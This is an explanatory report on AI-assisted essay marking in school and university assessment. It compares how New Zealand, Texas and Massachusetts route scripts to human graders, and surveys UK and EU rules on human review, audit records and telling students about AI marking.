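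The agency sends three groups of responses to human graders. It picks about 10% of responses at random. It adds those on which the program's confidence falls below the 10th percentile, which are often on the border between two scores. It also sends responses with certain condition codes, which are labels for unusual answers, such as those with vocabulary new to the program. Responses with other condition codes don't go to a human grader. For example, an essay of fewer than nine words automatically gets a zero.

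The program starts out trained on answers from earlier tests. During marking, the contractor also uses graders' scores from the random sample to retrain it. The new version then rescores every response, and those it flags as low-confidence or unusual go to people too. Because both versions flag responses, a larger share goes to people overall.

The low-confidence rule seems to work, since the agency found that the program did poorly on those responses. The condition code for unfamiliar vocabulary was less useful. Graders nearly always agreed with the program about those answers, so the agency is considering no longer sending them to graders. It could make that decision only because graders had marked the answers without seeing the program's scores.

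None of the three rules depends on how close a student is to a performance level, which is the main concern in New Zealand. Texas has more reason than New Zealand to spread its checks, because it reports each student's points as well as the level. But a student one point short of a level can still get a machine score that nobody has checked.

The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024 because of hybrid scoring. The redesigned tests had six or seven times as many written questions as before, which would have made scoring by people alone very slow.

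According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a parent who doubts a score can request a rescore through the school district, whose testing staff submit the request online within a set window. A person then scores the response, and the district gets the result. The state waives the rescoring fee if the score changes.

Rescoring can correct a mistake on a script that wasn't routed to a human scorer, but someone has to suspect the mistake first. A zero on a good writer's essay would raise suspicion, but a score one point too low probably wouldn't, and the fee discourages families from asking when they are unsure. Texas could make this fairer by offering a free rescore to any student whose machine score narrowly missed a performance level.

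### Routing as a rule

A simple routing rule sends a script to a person if any of these is true:

c < t  
|a − b| > d  
u < r

- c is the model's confidence in its score, and t is the threshold below which a person must look.
- a and b are two scores for the same script, perhaps from two models, and d is the largest difference the authority will accept.
- u is a random number between 0 and 1, and r is the share of scripts to check at random.

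New Zealand's pass-mark rule adds a fourth condition for checking a script, that its total is within a few points of the pass mark. Low confidence and disagreement are signs that a score may be wrong, and an error near the pass mark could change whether the candidate passes. Random checks select scripts without considering how likely an error is or whether it would matter, so they find few errors for the work involved.

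Suppose an AI marks 10,000 scripts and gets 800 scores wrong. The rule for choosing which scripts to check sends 2,500 to human graders, including 480 of those with wrong scores. This is much better than chance, since 19% of the scripts sent to graders have wrong scores, compared with 4% of the rest. The graders correct 80% of the errors they see, or 384, and introduce no new ones. That leaves 416 wrong scores, including 96 that graders checked but missed and 320 on scripts that nobody checked.

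| Version | Wrong scores sent to people | Corrected | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rule | 480 | 384 | 416 |
| Graders correct every error they see | 480 | 480 | 320 |
| Better routing, same graders | 600 | 480 | 320 |
| 2,500 scripts chosen at random | 200 | 160 | 640 |

Even a perfect interface with perfect graders would remove only the 96 errors that people saw and missed, because one-click overrides and highlighted evidence can't help with scripts nobody opens. In this example, sending people 600 of the wrong scores instead of 480 would correct as many errors as making the graders infallible.

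Graders in New Zealand and Texas mark scripts without seeing the machine's score, so disagreeing with it takes them no extra effort. They can still misjudge a script, but the remaining risk of a wrong score is mostly in the scripts they don't mark.

### The Massachusetts essays

In summer 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores on the state's MCAS tests didn't match their essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The teacher alerted the principal and district leaders in mid-July. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found that one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. A third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

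The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) traced the errors to a temporary technical problem that affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. DESE described this as an average of one or two students per district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is almost ten each. The testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the score distributions in randomly selected batches were checked again. DESE said the problem was resolved in early August, before families would normally receive full reports in the autumn.

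The teacher caught the error because DESE gives districts preliminary results and time to question them. This discrepancy period is a useful safeguard because a teacher knows how a student usually writes, unlike a grader who sees one anonymous essay. But it depends on someone comparing scores with essays, and the fault had affected 145 districts by the time a teacher in one of them prompted the correction.

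People were already checking some of the scores. DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* explains that a computer gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and a person also scores 10% of them. (In grade 10, a person scores every essay.) If that 10% was a random sample of all the essays, it should have included about 140 of the 1,400 with wrong scores. DESE's statement to Boston.com doesn't explain why the checks didn't reveal the problem.

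The fault may have occurred after the checks, or staff may have been watching only the overall level of agreement, where 140 bad scores among 75,000 would have been hard to notice. A rule that reported every large gap between the two scores would have caught even a single zero on a script that a person had scored as a six.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for high-stakes results. If 20% had been checked, people would have reviewed about 280 of the bad scores and missed about 1,120. Investigating a single six-point difference could have led to all of them, as the teacher's complaint did. Sending every full-length essay that scored zero to a person would also help with this sort of fault, and probably wouldn't cost much.

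In New Zealand, a person checks the results as a whole before they leave the scoring system, according to ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026). This check could reveal a sudden run of zeros, but not that one essay was misjudged.

### What random checks find

Confidence thresholds miss errors that the model makes confidently. An AI that has learned to reward long essays may give a long, empty one a high score with high confidence. *Principles of AI use in marking*, from England's exams regulator Ofqual, warns that the confidence measures of current AI systems don't necessarily reflect real-world accuracy. Changing the threshold won't fix this if the model's confidence has little to do with whether its scores are right.

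Very large errors were rare in the scripts that New Zealand's graders marked in 2026. The AI and the grader differed by at least two points on a rubric item in about 254 of 129,624 comparisons, and by three or four points in only 19. Dong and Darr recommend investigating these cases, especially those where the model hadn't reported low confidence. An earlier review by the same research council, NZCER (2026), found six outliers, and NZQA has since added checks on the text that can send such essays to a person.

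But those comparisons cover only scripts chosen for human marking. New Zealand takes no random sample of the rest, so the published agreement rates don't apply to the 70% of scripts that people never see. These are probably easier to score, since they exclude the ones the model was unsure about. Nobody has shown how much easier, and Dong and Darr recommend adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts to find out.

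In the worked example, 320 of the 7,500 scripts that the rule didn't send to people have wrong scores. If graders mark a random sample of 750 from the 7,500, they should see about 32 wrong scores. Assuming they recognise all of them, the authority can estimate that about 4% of the 7,500 are wrong, with a 95% range of roughly 210 to 430 scripts. Correcting 32 errors is a small benefit for the work of marking 750 scripts. The estimate is more useful, because the authority can use it to check whether its threshold is in the right place.

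A sample that size can still miss a fault like the one in Massachusetts, which affected about one essay in 540. A random sample of 750 would contain one or two such essays on average, with about a one in four chance of containing none. Random checks are good at measuring common errors, but for rare, severe ones, an authority also needs rules about suspicious scores and a way for teachers to complain.

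Some scripts don't need a human grader. In the second round of 2025, 1,360 empty responses made up about a quarter of New Zealand's low-confidence group. Software can identify blank responses, so graders could spend that time on other work.

### The union's objections and NZQA's case

NZQA's main argument for AI marking is speed. Schools wanted results sooner so they would have more time before the next test to help students who had failed. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* reports that AI and other improvements brought results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks in 2025. The AI finishes quickly, but NZQA allowed about four weeks for the human checks. Every extra script sent to a grader uses up some of the time the AI saved, so an authority under pressure to publish sooner will be tempted to check less.

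NZQA's chief executive writes in *Embracing AI in student assessments* (Klinkum, 2025) that AI won't replace the agency's subject specialists and that cutting costs isn't the aim. In an email that March, he wrote that NZQA would spend less on markers but expected no overall savings in the short to medium term, because connecting the new system to its existing software was expensive. Minutes from another PPTA committee list lower costs among the aims of NZQA's next project, AI-assisted marking of NCEA Level 1 subjects.

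NZQA's talking points also describe the 2025 results as at least as accurate as human marking. The agreement figures can't show that the AI is more accurate than people, because they measure it against people's marks. Its marks do come close to people's on this test. In 2026, 84.5% of its totals for a piece of writing were within one point of the grader's, on a 16-point scale.

The union argues in its paper that AI may inflate or compress grades, and that on complex work it agrees with human graders less than they agree with each other. Compression is a problem in university essays, but there was little sign of it here. The AI's totals averaged 0.29 points lower than the graders' and were slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points compared with 2.29. The objection is stronger for other subjects. Klinkum told the minister in 2025 that the writing test suited AI because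 the test's requirements were tightly defined, and that it was too early to judge whether AI would suit end-of-year exams. The minister nevertheless wants NZQA to be able to use automated marking by 2028, even for work that schools have traditionally marked themselves.

PPTA members have also raised concerns about bias and cultural context. Dong and Darr found no large differences between groups. The AI gave exactly the same score as the grader on 80.7% of rubric items for Māori students and 79.1% for others. This is good evidence that the AI added little bias of its own, but it can't rule out bias that the AI shares with the graders, because the AI learned from human marks. Testing for that would require experts to mark a sample while watching for cultural bias.

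The union also argues that marking national tests teaches teachers what the standard means and how students misunderstand it. NZQA accepts that many of its markers are teachers who learn from the work, but a system with a few dozen markers can't offer that experience to many people. Better routing of scripts won't change this, and it may make the work less instructive, because a teacher who marks mostly borderline and unusual scripts sees little of what ordinary students write. A random sample would give markers a more typical selection.

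The union wants a hybrid model in which AI assists and teachers keep control, and many members expect AI to save them time. NZQA also describes its AI as a member of the team whose work specialists check. But specialists check only about a third of the scripts, so the two sides still disagree about whether anyone should have to look at the rest.

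## Rules on human review and the record it must leave

New Zealand releases about 70% of its writing scores without a person seeing the scripts. An exam board in England couldn't do that for a GCSE, because the regulator requires human judgement in marking. Under exam rules, the EU's AI Act and UK data protection law, a person should be able to change an AI's score. The rules are less clear about whether that person has to read the work, and how anyone would know whether they had.

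### JCQ and Ofqual on the sole marker

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) represents the UK's main exam boards and sets rules for the coursework and other assessments that schools and colleges mark themselves. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) lets each school or college decide whether teachers may use AI to help with marking, but an AI tool can't be the sole marker. A person must review the work "in its entirety" and decide the mark, whatever the AI suggested, and remains responsible for that mark.

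A marking tool therefore has to show the grader the whole submission, not just the passages the AI picked out. The rule also prohibits sending graders only the low-confidence cases, or letting them approve a whole class's scores after reading a few scripts. But JCQ doesn't require graders to reach a judgement before seeing the AI's, so a teacher who reads a whole essay with the AI's score already filled in seems to comply.

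Individual exam boards have added their own guidance. City & Guilds' *Assessment marking using AI with confidence* accepts that reviewing every submission in full may reduce the time saved. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* says colleges must tell the board if they use AI for marking, but don't need its permission.

Ofqual's position follows from its definition of an assessor as a person who makes judgements about a learner's attainment, which excludes AI, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains. However, Ofqual's 2024 policy paper classed software that applies marks fixed in advance by experts as a non-AI system. In a blog post, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and marker training but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking."

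How much the person has to do is still unsettled. The working paper that Ofqual published with the blog post mostly objects to AI as the "sole" marker, but once says that using AI as the "sole or primary marker" would break the rules. The difference matters for pre-filled scores. If the AI proposes every mark and the teacher changes one in ten, the AI isn't the sole marker but is arguably the primary one.

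The paper compares several ways of combining people and AI. Having a person review every AI mark brings "no efficiency gain" and risks anchoring or uncritical approval. Having both mark separately, with a review where they differ, avoids anchoring, but a person still has to mark everything. Ofqual also requires marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's answer. With current AI, it would be hard to prove that a score didn't depend on only the first half of the answer, and a grader who reads only the highlighted sentences can't supply that proof.

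### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats systems for evaluating students' learning as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with amendments to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it goes wrong
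- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it.

Article 14 suggests that a marking tool should have an override control on every score, a way to turn suggestions off, and plain information about known weaknesses, such as a tendency to give full marks for definitions. It also suggests some form of warning about automation bias, though a warning about anchoring, which the article doesn't mention, barely changed how often the analysts of school improvement plans agreed with their AI.

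The article doesn't specify how much effort an override may take. A tool that accepts a score in one click but puts the override three screens away still lets the grader change the score. But the article calls for "appropriate human-machine interface tools," so a regulator could argue that such a design makes oversight ineffective.

These duties do not yet apply to marking tools. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the fields listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these fields include education.

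If a system is already in use before that date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private school could therefore keep using an unchanged tool from 2027 indefinitely, but a state school that counts as a public authority couldn't. Vendors replace the model behind a marking tool fairly often, so how long a tool stays exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

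Vendors and schools already have a weaker duty to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use these systems. These measures could include teaching graders about the errors the AI tends to make.

### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, defines a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement." According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the current rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards. People must be able to find out about such a decision, respond to it, get a person to intervene, and contest it.

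The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces these rules. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects the reviewer to understand the system, consider the information behind the decision, and have the authority to change it. The review must come before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some people's decisions unreviewed. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

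The guidance lists awarding grades among the decisions that may affect someone significantly. This probably includes a final degree mark but not a practice quiz. An institution that can't tell which students a decision will significantly affect should apply the safeguards to all of them.

The ICO has found that reviews in recruitment can easily fail this test. In a case study from its *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager can see each candidate's answers and an automated rating of red, amber or green. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on candidates rated green and only glances at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though she clicked the button to make them.

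A teacher reviewing AI-suggested marks might read the borderline essays carefully but approve the clear fails at a glance. In that case, only the students who failed have had an automated decision. The institution can't show that its process is compliant just by showing that the interface let the teacher open every essay.

The guidance may still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, though they aren't required to consider ordinary guidance.

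### What the rules require and leave open

| | JCQ | Ofqual | EU Article 14 | ICO draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a person change the score? | Yes, and must decide it | Yes, marking needs human judgement | Yes | Yes, or the safeguards apply |
| Must a person review every student's work? | Yes, in full | Unsettled | Not specified | Yes, or the safeguards apply |
| Must changing a score be as easy as accepting it? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
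| Must there be a record of the review? | Not specified for AI suggestions | Expects monitoring, but sets no format | Not in this article | Should be one |

JCQ has the clearest rule about reading the work, but no test of whether someone has read it. In its section on marking, JCQ asks for clear records when a student's use of AI affects the mark, but not when the teacher uses AI. A school could therefore follow the guidance and still be unable to tell a moderator which marks began as AI suggestions.

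### WISEflow's grade audit trail

WISEflow, a platform that universities use for exams and marking, keeps an ordinary audit trail of grades. Suppose a grader completes a rubric, WISEflow calculates a preliminary grade of 58, and she submits 62 instead. According to WISEflow's *Marking Tool Layout*, she then confirms the grade in a box where she can also add an internal note to the audit trail. If someone later unlocks the grade and she changes it to 64, the trail still shows the earlier 62.

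The grader's note is optional, and the box for it appears whether or not she changes the calculated grade, so agreeing with that grade saves her no work. The grading window also counts her annotations and comments. In the type of exam that includes automatically scored items, the platform labels them.

The trail would be less useful if an AI had suggested the 58. WISEflow's guide gives previously submitted grades as its example of what the trail contains. If the grader replaced the AI's score before submitting a grade, a trail of submitted grades would start at 62 and omit the AI's suggestion. To keep the human judgement visible, the tool would have to save the suggestion as a separate entry before the grader could change it.

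WISEflow lets an institution enforce a grade scale, so that the grade calculated from the rubric is final. This is reasonable when a person has filled in the rubric. If an AI had filled it in, the grader could override the grade only by changing the rubric scores.

A fuller record for the same essay might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
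| Suggested score, with model and rubric versions | 58 | What the AI proposed | Why it proposed it |
| Final score, name and time | 62, Dr Khan, 14 March, 10:42 | Who took responsibility, and when | Whether she read the essay |
| Reason | "The second experiment does support the claim" | A judgement that someone else can check | Whether she thought of it herself |
| Time with the essay open | 11 minutes | That she had time to read it | Whether she was paying attention |
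| Notice to the student | "AI suggested a mark; Dr Khan set the final one" | What the university told the student | Whether it was true |

In mark-first review, the record would also include the score Dr Khan gave before she saw the 58.

The tool has to save the AI's suggestion when it is made, because it may be impossible to reproduce later. Ofqual notes that a language model can give different marks to the same answer, and that companies can change their models without notice. Saving the AI's explanation is useful too, since it records what the grader saw. But Ofqual cites research showing that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it arrived at a score, so an appeals panel shouldn't assume that they do.

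### Time on page and override rates

Time records are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it was done well. At 240 words a minute, a 2,000-word essay takes more than eight minutes to read. A grader who had it open for 20 seconds almost certainly didn't read it, unless she had already done so on paper. If she had it open for 11 minutes, she may have read it closely or been away from her desk.

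Once graders know someone is checking the times, they can leave essays open while they do something else. The institution then loses even the evidence that short times used to provide.

Guidance from ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi with its own data protection rules, recommends recording how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output and why, and flagging reviewers who routinely agree with it. This is a sensible way to find cases that need a closer look.

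Tracking how often graders change AI-suggested scores becomes harmful if managers turn the rate into a target. Suppose a department expects graders to change at least 10% of scores, and a grader with 200 essays has found nothing wrong with the suggested scores. She can meet the target by raising 20 scores by one mark each. If one essay in 20 is a mark below a grade boundary, about one student gets a higher grade because of the target. The record would show 20 human decisions, although none involved any judgement about the work.

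Pressure to accept the AI's scores is just as bad as pressure to override them. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) covers earlier ICO advice that reviewers need the authority to override a system and the confidence that nobody will penalise them for it. A manager who questions only the graders with high override rates takes away that confidence. Having a second person mark a random sample of every grader's essays would be fairer.

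### Planted errors

An institution can test graders' vigilance more directly by planting wrong suggestions, as the Greek experiment did, and counting how many they correct. Exam boards similarly add scripts with agreed marks to examiners' marking queues to see whether the examiners' marks match.

Suppose 20 graders each review 200 essays, and five of the suggested scores each grader sees are planted errors. If they correct 70 of the 100 errors, the overall detection rate is probably between about 60% and 79%. That estimate is precise enough to show that the review misses many errors, and perhaps to compare two versions of the screen. Five errors per grader are too few to judge one person, because a grader who corrects three of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

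People in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught most mixed-up digits but missed most errors that required understanding the rules to spot, so a test made up of obvious slips would make graders look more vigilant than they are. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones and include scores that are too high and too low. The test also needs suggestions known to be right, to measure over-correction.

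Planting errors either adds work for graders or puts current students' marks at risk. Using old essays protects current students, but if 20 graders each read five extra essays at 10 minutes an essay, the extra reading takes almost 17 hours. Using current students' essays adds no reading at first, but the 30 missed errors would give students wrong marks. Restoring the AI's original suggestions wouldn't fully correct the marks, because a grader who noticed an error may still have moved the score only part of the way to the right one. Someone would have to mark all 100 essays again without seeing the planted scores.

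Graders may also resent being tricked, or waste time looking for traps. An institution can reduce these problems by telling graders that the tests exist, using the results to improve the tool, and giving each grader their own results privately. Knowing about the tests would probably make graders more careful than usual, so the measured detection rate might be a little too high.

### Telling students

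The rules on telling students that AI is used in marking are patchy. JCQ's section on marking doesn't mention telling them. Ofqual reports strong agreement among assessment experts that students should know when AI scores their work. UK law requires more if a decision counts as solely automated. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that, under the ICO's draft guidance, people need information about the particular decision, and a general privacy notice isn't enough.

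*Making AI work for students* (November 2026), a report by the Office for Students (England's university regulator) and the charity Advance HE, draws on conversations with over 300 students and staff. It suggests that good practice is likely to include telling students where and how AI has contributed to teaching materials and feedback.

Universities have an incentive to be vague about AI grading. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, cites studies in South Africa and South Korea in which students often distrusted it. He also argues that students lose access to their instructor's expertise when AI drafts the feedback and the instructor barely engages with it. A notice can't restore that access, but it can at least show students whether a person read their work.

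Showing students the AI's suggested score would help them question an override that looks unfair. But students are much more likely to complain when a grader lowers the suggested score, say from 62 to 58, than when a grader raises it. Graders would soon learn that lowering a score brings complaints, and would correct fewer suggested scores that are too high. A reasonable compromise is to tell every student that the AI suggested a score and who set the final one, and to give the suggested score to any student who challenges the mark.

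### Academic judgement at UK universities

Students in England and Wales can complain about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but they cannot use it to argue that an essay deserved a better mark, because the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents the OIA from considering matters of academic judgement. In *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, October 2026), Jim Dickinson argues that AI marking could weaken this protection for universities.

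Dickinson's argument rests on the OIA's definition of academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A judgement doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. The OIA can also examine the facts of a case and the fairness of the process. Dickinson treats who or what decided the mark as a question of fact, so a student who can't dispute an expert's opinion of an essay can still dispute whether an expert formed one.

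In a July 2025 case at the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to an AI detection tool. If the university had used AI openly, the marker would have had to explain what they did after seeing the AI's suggestion.

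Dickinson argues that a suggested mark quickly becomes the default, and that AI saves time only if the academic doesn't redo the thinking. He is answering the usual defence of AI marking, which is that the judgement remains human because a person checks and signs off the marks. He quotes a vice-provost who wrote that judgement stays "firmly with the educator."

That answer seems too strong. An academic who reads an essay and agrees with the AI's 62 has still formed an opinion, even if the 62 influenced it. Universities already treat sighted second marking as academic judgement. AI can also save time on comments, as Jisc's dual marking does, while the academic thinks about the mark as carefully as before.

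Dickinson also uses the Greek experiment to argue that deference to AI tends to hurt students, but the teachers in that experiment left even more of the error uncorrected when the AI's score was too high than when it was too low.

His argument is much stronger if nobody read the work. A university that releases machine marks by default, or lets staff approve a whole class at once, would struggle to show that an expert had formed any opinion. Even then, the OIA couldn't decide that the essay deserved a 65. The university would probably have to get an academic to mark it properly.

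The July 2025 case doesn't settle how the OIA would treat a university that openly uses AI, because the university in that case denied using it. If AI were involved, a record would make the marker's account more convincing. A score and a few notes about the essay, saved before the marker saw the AI's suggestion, would be much better evidence of independent academic judgement than a final score and a name, which would show only that someone had approved the mark.
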